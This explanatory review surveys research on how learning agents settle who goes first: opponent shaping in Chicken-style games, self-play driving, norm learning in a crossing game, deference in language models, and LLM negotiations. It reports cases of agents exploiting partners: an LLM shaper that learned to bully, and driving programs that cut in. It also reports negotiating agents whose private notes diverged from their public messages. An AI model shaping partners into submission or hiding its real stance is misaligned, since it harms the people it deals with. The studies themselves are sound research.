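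How much an agent loses by teaching its partner to yield depends on how bad a clash is. In Littman and Stone's game, a clash is only half a point worse than yielding. At the gap, a clash is 8 points worse than yielding, and the established asserter earns 7 points more per encounter than the yielder. A Bully that needed 100 crashes to teach its partner would need another 114 encounters to make up the loss. That many crashes is acceptable in a simulator, where most of this learning takes place, but not on a road.

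Opponent shaping is a more flexible approach, in which an agent keeps learning but takes into account how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. The best-known method is LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". An ordinary learner calculates how its payoff would change if it asserted slightly more and its partner stayed the same. LOLA first moves the partner ahead by one learning step. At the gap, that step takes the second driver's chance of asserting from b to

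b′ = b + η(5 − 13a),

where η is the size of the step. The first driver's advantage from asserting slightly more becomes

(5 − 13b′) + 13η(2 + 13a).

The last term is always positive. It is the benefit to the first driver of making the second more timid.

This works well against an ordinary learner, but two shapers can get stuck asserting against each other. When both drivers assert every time, an ordinary learner finds asserting 8 points worse than yielding, so it asserts less. For a LOLA learner, the formula gives −8 + 299η, which is positive once η exceeds about 0.027. Two LOLA learners then keep asserting, because each calculates that the other is about to yield.

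Hutter's simulations included this kind of failure. An agent scored 40 for asserting against a yielder and 0 for yielding to an asserter, while each agent scored 30 if both yielded and −30 if they clashed. The agents could also predict each other's choices. LOLA agents with a moderate η of 3 averaged between 33 and 39 against agents with other settings, but only 21 against agents with the same setting. With simplified versions of the method and a large enough η, both agents could end up asserting. In *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent that modelled its partner also beat an ordinary adaptive learner at Chicken but clashed with another shaper.

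Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tried shaping with a small language model. In each run with two ordinary learners, one ended up asserting and the other yielding, so the average payoff was 2.00. The researchers then trained one of the two as a shaper, which updated only after its partner had been through five rounds of learning. The shaper earned 2.98 and its partner 1.01, because the shaper became aggressive early in training, in effect learning to play Bully.

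An ordinary learner given a summary of past play did not achieve this result, so the shaper's advantage did not come only from having more information. Shaping can also help both players. In Stag Hunt, a game where two players do best by taking the same risk together, adding a shaper raised both players' payoffs from 1.30 to 3.96. The model could answer with only a single token, so the experiment did not test what larger models could achieve by talking.

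### Meeting strangers

All of these agents faced the partners they had trained with. A role can be much less useful in cross-play, where an agent meets partners that trained separately.

Suppose many pairs of learners train at the gap, and each pair ends up with one driver who always goes and one who always waits. Drivers from different pairs then meet at random. Half of their encounters go smoothly, a quarter end in a crash, and in another quarter both drivers wait. The average payoff is −1.75, compared with 1.5 between drivers who trained together. After training, these drivers do worse with strangers than they would in the mixed equilibrium, where drivers have no fixed roles and the average payoff is −0.77.

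Drivers that learned to assert score worst with strangers, averaging −2.5, while those that learned to yield average −1. The asserters trained with partners that always yielded, but only half of strangers yield, and asserting is the better choice only when more than 62% do.

One remedy is to train the agent with partners who behave differently, so that it has to respond to what each one does. Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021), in *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, did this for a situation much like the gap, where neither car has priority and the two cannot communicate.

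Each car had a cooperativeness setting, c, between 0 and 0.5. At 0, a car earned rewards only for its own progress, and at 0.5 its reward was the same whichever car went first. Neither car could see the other's setting. In simulation, the trained cars got through over 99% of the time and also coped with unfamiliar driving policies.

At the gap, a driver who gives weight c to the other's payoff and 1 − c to his own has a yield threshold of (8 + 7c)/13, which rises from 62% at c = 0 to 88% at c = 0.5. Killing and colleagues found that two cars at the same extreme do poorly together. Two uncooperative cars played Chicken, while two highly cooperative ones hesitated because neither had a preference about who went first. Training with varied partners therefore does not guarantee that every pair will coordinate well.

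### Self-play on the road

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. If one network controls two cars, it cannot learn to always go, because the other car would follow the same rule. Its rule has to depend on something that differs between the cars, such as their positions, speeds or goals.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving program this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with up to 150 road users in each simulated world. They also varied the partners by giving each road user its own mixture of rewards for behaviour such as reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. The network received the reward settings of the road user it was controlling but not those of the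 others, so it had to learn to drive among them without being given their driving styles.

The program learned only gradually to take turns when merging. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of cars to merge into one. After 100 million simulated steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion, or about 90 million kilometres, all of them merged reliably. The finished program also adjusted to what other drivers did. For example, it turned left across oncoming traffic if the approaching car yielded and waited if it did not.

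The program outperformed the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks without having seen any human driving. In one benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that in five of them it was at fault and could have avoided the crash. But the other vehicles in these benchmarks mostly followed simple rules, in one case along routes that people had driven, and did not negotiate as people do. The program also averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but that was when it controlled all the traffic, with settings that put safety first.

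Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured more directly how a driving program trained by self-play performs among other kinds of drivers. They used a much simpler reward of 1 point for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. After the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated driving, cars running the program collided in 1.0% of test scenarios when driving among copies of themselves. Among recorded human traffic, they collided in 2.7% of scenarios and were at fault in 2.1%.

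The program drove fast, squeezed through narrow openings and cut in on other cars. It did so partly because the usual training method gives a reward less weight the later it comes, so every second of waiting lowers the reward's value. No part of the reward encouraged patience to offset this, and the program's copies had learned to cope with the same style of driving.

The recorded cars could not react, whereas real drivers would sometimes brake for a pushy car, so the collision rate on a road could be lower. But braking would also hide how much the program relied on others to give way. The researchers also trained agents only against the recordings. These agents were at fault in 0.2–0.3% of scenarios with recorded traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% when they met one another. Both kinds of agent did better with the kind of partner they had trained with.

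A separate safety check can limit the damage. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, trains its planner with self-play and then screens each candidate path for collisions before the truck takes one. This check can reject a path that leads to a crash, but it could still accept every path that makes other drivers wait.

Cornelisse and colleagues changed the training by adding a penalty for straying too far from a model of human driving. With only 30 minutes of human data, the rate of at-fault collisions among recorded traffic fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. The agents also followed other cars at a greater distance and yielded more at intersections. But in the 200 hardest scenarios, the agents trained with human data were still at fault in 2.1–2.8% of cases, partly because some recorded cars cut in so abruptly that a collision was almost impossible to avoid.

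## Can an agent be taught the human norms for who goes first?

Cars that train with copies of themselves can agree on who goes first without learning the rule people use. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a driving program this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road yielded in 59% of the encounters. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the program, the yielding changed in only one encounter.

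The program had no incentive to learn the rule, because its reward included nothing for yielding at these lines and, among copies of itself, any other way of settling the order worked just as well. Such a reward is also hard to add, because Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded. The program also got no reward for stopping for pedestrians at crosswalks, and it stopped for a waiting pedestrian only 39% of the time.

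A designer who wants an agent to follow human norms can give it some concern for the other party, let it copy people, or state the norms explicitly.

### Concern for the other party

Psychologists use the term social value orientation (SVO) for how much weight people give to someone else's outcome compared with their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied it to driving. They describe each driver by an angle φ and assume that the driver maximises

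cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (other driver's reward).

At 0°, a driver cares only about himself; at 45°, about both drivers equally; and at 90°, only about the other driver. At −45°, he wants to do better than the other driver.

With the payoffs from the gap, and φ between 0° and 90°, asserting is the better choice when

q > (8 + 15 tan φ) / (13 + 13 tan φ).

The yield threshold is 62% at 0° and 88% at 45°. Above about 68° the driver always yields, and at −45° he always asserts.

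The program estimates each driver's angle from how the driver moves. It works out the path a driver would take at each possible angle and favours the angles whose paths match what the driver does. The researchers tested this on 92 recorded merges on an American highway. Compared with a forecast that treated other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes, modelling drivers as purely selfish players in a game cut the error by 5%, and adding the estimated angles cut it by 25%. By these estimates, merging drivers were more competitive than those already in the lane.

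The angle seems to describe what drivers are doing at the moment more than what they are like. In one merge, a driver looked selfish while blocking another car, considerate three seconds later when he dropped back, and selfish again once the other car was in. *Who goes first?* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from linked simulators in which people met as drivers and pedestrians. Pedestrians' decisions depended mostly on how the vehicle approached, and personality traits had a limited effect at unmarked crossings.

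The measure itself also has problems. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out that the measure requires splitting rewards into one's own and the other's, although both drivers benefit from avoiding a collision. A driver who waits at the gap may be considerate or may just expect the other to go. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that a single angle cannot separate a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about themselves or the other driver.

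Designers can also choose the angle for their own car, as *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) did to make a car yield to pedestrians when necessary. But a car that gives weight to everything another driver wants may become too cautious, because it tries to reduce costs that it did not cause. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, had already proposed counting only the inconvenience that the car adds. Their car minimises

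own cost + λ · max(0, human's cost − human's cost in the baseline),

where λ sets how courteous the car is and the baseline is what would have happened to the human otherwise.

The choice of baseline can determine who goes first. Suppose the human at the gap will wait if the car goes, and go if the car waits. If the baseline is an empty street, the human would have scored 5, so the human loses 7 points when the car goes first. The car then scores 5 − 7λ for going and −2 for waiting, so it waits whenever λ is above 1. If the baseline is the car driving on as before, the human would have had to wait anyway, so going adds no inconvenience and the car goes however large λ is.

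Sun and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation where a human was turning right and the car was coming from the left. The car yielded if the baseline assumed it was absent or fully cooperative, and went first if the baseline assumed it kept its speed. A designer has to know who is entitled to go first before choosing between these baselines.

The courtesy term helped describe how people drive. The researchers fitted cost functions to 100 recorded lane changes and tested them on another 53, and the version with courtesy produced paths closer to the real ones. They warn that λ is hard to set, and that people's own level of courtesy may not be right for a car. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) used an SVO angle to weight the courtesy term. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*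 (2026) applied the empty-street baseline to route choice, penalizing each car for the delay it causes everyone else.

### A crossing game

Yang, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, instead looked for norms in how people behave and wrote them down for an AI agent. They recruited 96 adults to play a computer game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the point where their straight paths cross at right angles. Players could only speed up or slow down, using two keys, and each game lasted about six seconds. They did not know whether they faced one of two other people in their session or a simple program. The experiment produced 3,456 games between people.

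Each player started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 were gone. The first to cross gained another 50. In a collision, both lost all their points, and the vehicle scored −100 and the pedestrian −150.

Ignoring points lost for changing speed, a player who lets the other cross first gets 50 points, while one who presses on gets 100 if the other yields. The vehicle therefore does better by pressing on when the pedestrian is more than 75% likely to yield, and the pedestrian does better by pressing on when the vehicle is more than 80% likely to yield. The unequal penalties give the vehicle only slightly more reason to be assertive.

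Two players together earn between 50 and 150 points if they don't collide, and lose 250 if they do. Their total doesn't depend on who goes first, but it is higher when they settle the order early and rarely change speed.

The researchers used this total to sort the games by quality. In the best ones, one player kept a constant speed while the other accelerated through. In the middle group, both accelerated until one braked. In the worst collision-free games, both accelerated and then both braked before one crossed.

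### The three principles

By comparing these groups, Yang, Liu and colleagues arrived at three principles. Outcome predictability means that both players can soon tell how the encounter will end. The researchers trained a small neural network to estimate, from the last second of movement, the chances that the pedestrian goes first (p₁), that the vehicle goes first (p₂) and that they collide (p₃). They measured the uncertainty of this forecast by its entropy,

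h = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃).

If one outcome has a 90% chance and the other two have 5% each, the entropy h is 0.57 bits. If each player has a 45% chance of going first and there is a 10% chance of a collision, h is 1.37 bits. The researchers added up h over time and set the limit for a good game at 5.27, which a pair reaches after 3.3 seconds if all three outcomes stay equally likely. Low entropy alone is not enough, since entropy is also zero when a collision is certain.

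Value alignment means that one player presses on while the other holds back. The researchers computed an SVO angle for each player at every moment:

θ = arctan(r_other / r_self).

Here r_other is exp(a₂) and r_self is exp(a₁) · exp(v₁ − m), where a₁ and a₂ are the two players' average speeds so far, v₁ is the player's current speed and m is a typical human speed. Pedestrian speeds are doubled to make them comparable with vehicle speeds. In the best games, the two angles soon added up to about 90°. The sum was lower when both players raced ahead and higher when both held back.

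Despite the name, this sum depends only on speed. Multiplying the tangents of the two angles cancels the average speeds and leaves

tan θ₁ · tan θ₂ = exp(2m − v₁ − v₂).

The angles add up to 90° when this product is 1, which happens when the players' current speeds average m. One fast and one slow player meet this condition, but so do two players moving at the typical speed who are about to collide. So the sum can show that both are rushing or both are dawdling, but it cannot confirm that they have taken different roles.

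Advantage awareness, which has no single formula, means that the player in the better position keeps priority. The experimenters varied the starting positions and speeds, and the player with the better start tended to cross first. Position had a larger effect than speed, as Siebinga and colleagues also found with merging drivers. When the starts were equal, the vehicle went first more often.

The researchers turned this into two instructions. At the start, a player with an advantage should accelerate and the other should keep its speed. Later, the vehicle should be more assertive and the pedestrian more cautious, because a collision is worse for the pedestrian. Whether it is fair to give priority to the party with less to lose is a separate question.

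### Language models with and without the principles

Language models were too slow to play the game live, so the researchers tested them on recordings. They picked 6,924 moments when a person had chosen to accelerate, brake or keep a constant speed, with equal numbers of each. At each moment, a model took over that person's role for two seconds while the other player followed the recording. The outcome-forecasting network estimated the chances of a collision and of the model's player going first.

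Given only a description of the game and the recent movements, none of the five models matched people on both measures:

| Model | Collision risk compared with people | Chance of going first compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Higher | No increase |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Higher | No increase |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Higher | No increase |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Higher | Higher |
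| GPT-5.4-Mini | Lower | Lower |

The models went wrong in different ways. DeepSeek kept a constant speed at two thirds of these moments, twice as often as people did. Doubao braked at only 10% of them. Llama braked more often than people but still raised the risk of a collision, so it must often have braked at the wrong times.

Asking a model to predict the other player's actions over the next second before it chose a speed barely changed its decisions. The researchers took this prompt from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), where language models did poorly in turn-based games when they needed to coordinate.

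Another prompt gave the model a risk-averse personality, in which fear of a collision outweighed the wish to cross. Collisions became less likely, but the models went first significantly less often than people. Llama now braked at 57% of the moments, and GPT accelerated at only 11%. The models deferred too much because their threshold for yielding was wrong, and being more afraid of a collision does not improve a forecast of the other player. If a vehicle treats the penalty of 100 as if it were 200, its yield threshold rises from 75% to 83%, so it waits in some encounters where going would be better.

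When the prompt included the three principles, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama went first about as often as people and had a lower collision risk. Doubao went first more often than people, but its collision risk was no higher. GPT still went first less often than people, though the gap was smaller than with any other prompt.

Besides the principles, however, the prompt gave the models the running entropy, both SVO angles and advice on whether they had the better start, none of which the other prompts included. The entropy came from the same network that the researchers used to score the models. The recordings therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from the norms and how much from the extra information.

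### Live play

For a live test, the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy the decisions DeepSeek had made under each prompt. These networks received only positions, speeds, timing and their role as input, so the principles could help only through what the networks had learned. The researchers then recruited 24 new people, who each played 18 games against each network. They told the players that the pairing worked as in the first experiment, but every opponent was one of the networks.

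The network trained on decisions made with the three principles earned a total, together with its partners, nearly four times that of the baseline and 43% above that of human pairs. The reported ratios and the participants' individual averages imply roughly these scores per game:

| DeepSeek's prompt | Agent | Human partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the game only | 21 | 9 | 30 |
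| Predict the other player first | 47 | 32 | 79 |
| Risk-averse personality | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Three principles | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| Two people, from the first experiment | 41.5 | 41.5 | 83 |

The gain was fourfold mainly because the baseline did so badly. Risk aversion alone provided 76 of the 89 extra points, and the principles raised the total by another 12%. That is still useful, because the agent and its partners both scored more than they did with the risk-averse version. The agent told to predict its partner earned about as much for itself as the risk-averse one, but its partners earned about half as much.

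People scored about 17 points more than the agent that followed the principles. Crossing first is worth 50 points, so the agent probably let them go first more often than not. This doesn't lower the total score, but it might matter to the agent's own passenger.

The comparison with human pairs also needs some caution. Those scores came from different people, whom the researchers had paid between 75 and 150 yuan according to their final rank. A player could therefore gain by doing better than others, even if that lowered the pair's total. Payment by rank can give players an incentive to reduce each other's rewards, but the paper leaves competitive angles out of its SVO measure because it says players had no such incentive.

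### Why copying people did worse

The researchers also trained four networks to copy people directly. One learned from all the human games, and the others learned from increasingly selective sets, the last containing only the best games. These four and the four networks that copied DeepSeek then played one another, 1,000 games per pairing. None of the networks that copied people did as well as the one trained on the three principles. Among those that copied people, the network that learned only from the best games did worst.

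In the best games, one player gives way almost at once. According to Yang, Liu and colleagues, a network trained only on these games has no example of two players accelerating towards the crossing until one backs off, so it doesn't learn how to respond when this happens. Selecting games by their result also removes the cases in which someone kept going and crashed. In the remaining games, everyone who accelerated through met a player who let them pass, which makes asserting oneself look safer than it is.

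Copying also reproduces people's faults, including any habit of yielding to some pedestrians more readily than to others.

The researchers' evidence supports a claim about small networks that copy a few thousand decisions and never practise, which is narrower than their conclusion that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination. Cornelisse and colleagues, who combined self-play with 30 minutes of human driving, also tested a program that only imitated the same amount of driving. It was at fault for a collision in 12.5% of scenarios with recorded traffic, compared with 0.7% for the combination. With 52 days of data, the imitation-only program was still at fault in 1.6% of scenarios, and it collided in 6.1% when it drove among copies of itself. Human examples seem to work much better when the agent can also practise what to do when things go wrong. This approach also doesn't require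 anyone to write the norms down.

Explicit norms can also guide an agent that learns by practice. The Tsinghua team trained two agents by reinforcement learning. One was rewarded only for its own results, while the other was also rewarded for low entropy and for SVO angles that add up to 90°. In training, the estimated collision risk settled at about 15% for the first agent and 5% for the second. When the researchers added both agents to the tournament, the second had the highest scores, while the first did well but its partners did poorly.

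The two rewards differed in other ways. The second agent also earned a reward for increasing the pair's combined payoff, and its penalty for collision risk was twice as large. Its reward had no separate term for advantage awareness. Both agents had trained against networks like those they met in the tournament, so the result does not show how they would do with unfamiliar partners.

### When the other player is a copy

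Advantage awareness helped little in the test on recordings. Adding it to either of the other principles sometimes did not reduce collision risk further, probably because the recorded player had already decided whether to press on or yield. It mattered much more when the networks played copies of themselves, and those trained without it consistently scored lower.

Under value alignment, the agent should accelerate if both players are holding back and brake if both are pressing on. Two copies that notice the same problem at the same time make the same correction, so they both accelerate and then both brake. Advantage awareness gives them different instructions because one has the better start or is the vehicle, so it serves as a convention, like arrival order at the gap.

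The game always includes such a difference, because even with equal starts one player is a vehicle and the other a pedestrian. Two identical delivery robots that reach a doorway at the same moment, with the same amount to lose, would need some other cue.

### From the keyboard to the street

The principles come from a very simple keyboard game in which players could not swerve, wave or make eye contact, and lost points if they collided. It had no marked crossings and no rule of priority. In the linked simulators, Kalantari and colleagues found that pedestrians went first more often at marked crossings and when the vehicle would take longer to arrive. An agent trained only on this game would learn nothing about crossing markings, and its instruction that vehicles should be more assertive could be wrong where pedestrians have priority.

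All the participants were recruited through one university, and norms for crossing the road may differ elsewhere. The five language models were light versions, chosen partly for speed. Only DeepSeek's decisions were used in live play, and only through the small networks that copied them.

Researchers can check how well a simplified setting represents the street. *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation* compared drivers and pedestrians in linked simulators with recordings from similar places in the same British city, and found that people communicated through movement in similar ways in both. Yang, Liu and colleagues did not compare their game with real crossings, so for now the limit of 5.27 and the typical speed in their formulas apply only to the game.

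## How do language-model agents respond to status and to hard bargaining?

Players in the crossing game could show their intentions only by changing speed. Language-model agents mostly communicate in words, so they can claim to be in charge, state the least they will accept or threaten to walk away. Such claims may be false or irrelevant. An agent that gives them too much weight will defer too much, which usually hurts the person or company it represents.

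### Senior and junior models

In a 1972 experiment, people were more likely to change their judgement of an ambiguous figure if they believed their partner outranked them. Barkett (2026) adapted this test for language models in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*. Two models each rated the same film review from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive), then saw each other's rating and could revise their own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. Neither model had anything to gain or lose, so the test measured deference in judgement.

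He ran about 500 trials for each combination of models and labels:

| Models | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42% | 44% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | First senior, second junior | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
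| GPT-4.1 nano and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77% | 74% |

When two copies of the same model were paired, the one labeled senior deferred less than it did under equal labels, and the one labeled junior deferred more. When a stronger model was paired with a weaker one, the weaker model deferred about three quarters of the time regardless of its label. A senior label halved the stronger model's deference, while a junior label barely changed it.

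Barkett concludes that ability outweighs status, because a weaker model has reason to doubt itself when a better one disagrees. The figures only weakly support this. With equal labels or none, the stronger model deferred about as often as the weaker one, and without labels neither knew anything about its partner except the rating. A model can defer only when the two ratings differ, and two copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models do. That alone could explain why deference was higher in pairs of different models.

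The junior model was also partly following an instruction. The gap in deference of 35 percentage points appeared when the prompts assigned the roles outright and stated whose judgement should take precedence. In a pilot, Barkett described the models' credentials and expertise instead, and the gap was only 6 points, which could be chance. Someone who names one agent "team leader" in a group may change how that agent responds to correction without meaning to.

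Both are small, old OpenAI models. The experiment measured whether they changed their ratings, but a junior model is right to move towards a better rating. Changing a rating also differs from yielding a resource, because two raters can both move and meet in the middle.

### What a title adds to a forecast

A negotiator's title could affect a negotiation by changing what each side expects the other to hold out for. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 160 negotiations between language models over job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues. Each side had a private table of the points each outcome was worth to it, and a walk-away point, the lowest total it should accept.

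After the negotiations, a language model read each transcript and estimated what one of the negotiators wanted. The researchers then changed one detail at a time while keeping the transcript's evidence the same. Describing the negotiator as senior instead of junior raised the model's estimate of their walk-away point by 1.10 points on a 100-point scale, although the description carried no information about that point. The model was no better or worse at naming the negotiator's top priority.

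The effect is consistent but small compared with the estimates' average error of about 23 points. The experiment measured only the effect on estimates, not whether the change would lead a negotiator to concede more. All the estimates came from a single model.

The reader's own interests mattered much more than the label. Li and colleagues gave the reader a stake of its own, with priorities that either matched the negotiator's or opposed them. The reader correctly named the negotiator's top priority 67% of the time when their priorities matched and 52% of the time when they were opposed. It seems to have assumed that others wanted what it wanted. An agent that does this will misjudge which points the other side is willing to concede.

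The reader's stated confidence was close to calibrated on average but nearly useless for telling good guesses from bad ones. The reader was right about the top priority about 54% of the time, and its confidence averaged 54% when it was right and 52% when it was wrong.

### Authority without titles

Some agents gain influence even when nobody gives them a rank. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a village of 18 agents over 30 rounds. Two families had six members each, and the other six agents had no family. In each round, the agents discussed how to divide the work and made proposals to one another, but each decided for itself what to do. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals.

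Agents that made more proposals had more authority. How much an agent talked, how well it had done so far and how closely it identified with others had no reliable independent effect. These agents seem to have gained influence by suggesting what to do, whereas the pecking orders among reinforcement learners grew out of clashes. But causation could also run the other way, because an agent whose proposals succeed may then make more of them.

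Family ties affected who dealt with whom. When all the agents had similar skills, only 7% of proposals went from one family to the other, while 34% stayed within a family and 34% passed between families and agents without a family. Whether family ties also gave agents authority is less certain. One analysis found a strong effect for agents with a high social identity score, but the effect was weak or absent in a comparison of three language models.

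The agents' design also contributed to these results. Ji and colleagues gave the agents separate steps for reading others' emotions, judging others morally and updating their relationships. When the researchers removed these steps, average authority fell by 70% with two of the language models and by 39% with the third.

### Does training make models agreeable?

Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. People may prefer answers that agree with them, so this training could produce agents that give in too easily. Barkett suggests that the training could make models more sensitive to stated authority and more willing to revise their views. His experiment can't test that suggestion, because every model in it had been trained this way.

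Ji and colleagues argue that a general tendency to please cannot explain their results, because members of one family seldom accepted proposals from the other. The crossing game is also evidence against a tendency shared by all models, since one model went first less often than people did and another went first more often. These comparisons show that models differ, but isolating the effect of training would require comparing versions of the same model trained with and without a reward for agreeing.

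### What a fallback is worth

In a market, a party's power often depends on what it can get elsewhere if the talks fail. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way of working out what such a fallback, or outside option, is worth. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 points and would get d₁ and d₂ without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the division x and y that maximises the product of their gains from the deal:

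(x − d₁)(y − d₂), where x + y = 100.

The product is largest when both gain equally, so

x = d₁ + (100 − d₁ − d₂)/2.

If the first party can walk away with 40 points and the second with nothing, a deal worth 100 points creates 60 more than they would get without it. They split that gain equally, so the first ends up with 70 and the second with 30. Nash derived this rule from a few conditions, including that the parties should divide everything available and that parties in identical positions should receive the same.

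The better a party's fallback, the less sure it needs to be that the other will yield before holding out makes sense. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and each can hold out for 70 or yield. If only one holds out, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both yield, they get 50 each, and if both hold out, the talks fail and each gets its fallback. A party with no fallback should hold out only if the other is more than 60% likely to yield. With a fallback of 20, the threshold drops to 33%. With a fallback of 40, a party should always hold out, because even if the talks fail it gets more than the 30 it would get by yielding. If the other party has no fallback and knows this, it should accept 30.

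One objection is that if the first party could get 50 by continuing to talk, its threat to leave for 40 isn't credible, and the other party can ignore it. On this view, a fallback changes the division only if it is better than what the party would have got anyway. Nash's solution fits better when talks may collapse against both parties' wishes, leaving each with its fallback.

A negotiator who follows the rule and overestimates the other side's fallback by one point gives away half a point. An overestimate of 1.10 points, the amount a senior title added in the audit, would mean giving away about 0.55 points.

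### Bargaining over road space

In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two language-model agents divide a road, one representing all the self-driving vehicles on it and the other all the human-driven ones. In each round, both agents claimed a share, and they had a deal if their claims added up to no more than the whole road. The value of a deal fell by 10% with each further round, and after five rounds without one, the program divided the road in proportion to each side's traffic.

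Agents reached a deal in 32% of negotiations when both were told to bargain aggressively, compared with 99% when both were told to be fair, usually in the first round. These figures come from agents that also received general facts about traffic and safety.

Both sides lost out when they failed to agree. If they had equal traffic, each then got half the road, but the delay reduced the value of that half to 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 33% of the road at the start. Each would have done better to accept any share above 33% in the first round. Aggressive agents with equal traffic reached a deal in only 1 of 15 negotiations (7%), compared with 35% when one side had more traffic. A difference in traffic may have suggested which side should claim more, as arrival order did at the gap.

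Among aggressive agents, self-driving vehicles tended to get a larger share of the road than their share of the traffic when they were in the minority, and a smaller one when in the majority, as Nash's bargaining solution predicts. Suppose one side has 20% of the traffic. If the talks fail, the two sides' shares are worth about 13% and 52% after the delay. An immediate deal saves the remaining 34%, and splitting that equally gives them about 30% and 70%. However, agents that leaned towards equal shares would produce the same pattern.

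In 27% of negotiations between two fair agents, the agents left more of the road unclaimed than the researchers' standard for efficient use allowed, because both had asked for too little.

The agents reached a deal in 84% of negotiations when only the self-driving side was fair, but in 55% when only the human-driven side was. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the fair agent for human drivers used facts about reaction times and safe distances to justify larger claims. Without those facts, the deal rate rose from 55% to 70%. Telling an agent to be fair may change little if it can find good reasons to ask for more.

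The same researchers studied the agents' messages in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026). They counted an escalation whenever one agent pressured or dismissed the other, which then raised its claim in response. Escalation occurred in all 330 failed negotiations but in only 2.7% of the 750 successful ones. Part of this difference is due to the definition, because no claim can rise before the second round and many of the successful negotiations had ended by then.

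An agent's tone was a poor guide to what it would do. Each agent also wrote private notes, and Zhou and colleagues found that the attitude in those notes matched the attitude in its public message in only 44.5% of turns. The private and public claims were often identical even when the attitudes differed. An agent trying to predict whether another will yield should probably give more weight to the other's numbers than to its tone.

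Both papers describe the same set-up and the same number of negotiations, so they should not count as independent evidence. They also rely on one small model, Gemma 3 12B, which both wrote and classified the messages.

### Warm and dominant negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) compared negotiation styles in a much larger test, a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and they bargained over the price of a chair, a lease and a job offer in about 120,000 negotiations. Another language model then scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertive and competitive behaviour).

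Warm agents reached deals more often, but they got less for themselves in those deals, while dominant agents got more. In the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could gain by trading one issue against another, warm agents still did better overall because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal.

Whether a warm agent does better than a dominant one should depend on what happens when a negotiation fails. Suppose a dominant agent reaches a deal in 70% of its negotiations and wins 60 of 100 points in each deal, while a warm agent reaches a deal in 90% and wins 50 points in each. If a failed negotiation earns nothing, the dominant agent averages 42 points and the warm one 45. If both have a fallback worth 40 points, the dominant agent averages 54 and the warm one 49. Results from a competition in which failure leaves an agent much worse off may therefore not apply to a seller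 with other buyers waiting.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep talking even if the other treats it badly.

It is less clear whether dominance makes talks fail. The first analysis found no significant effect of dominance on the chance of a deal. Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse in the later published version, which covered more than 180,000 negotiations. A revised abstract of *Advancing AI Negotiations* links impasses to long conversations, which were associated with dominance. All these results are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written instructions that were better in other ways.

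The overall winner shows that an agent can press its claims and still be well liked. Its instructions were to work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for what it won for itself and the 97th for how satisfied its counterparts were.

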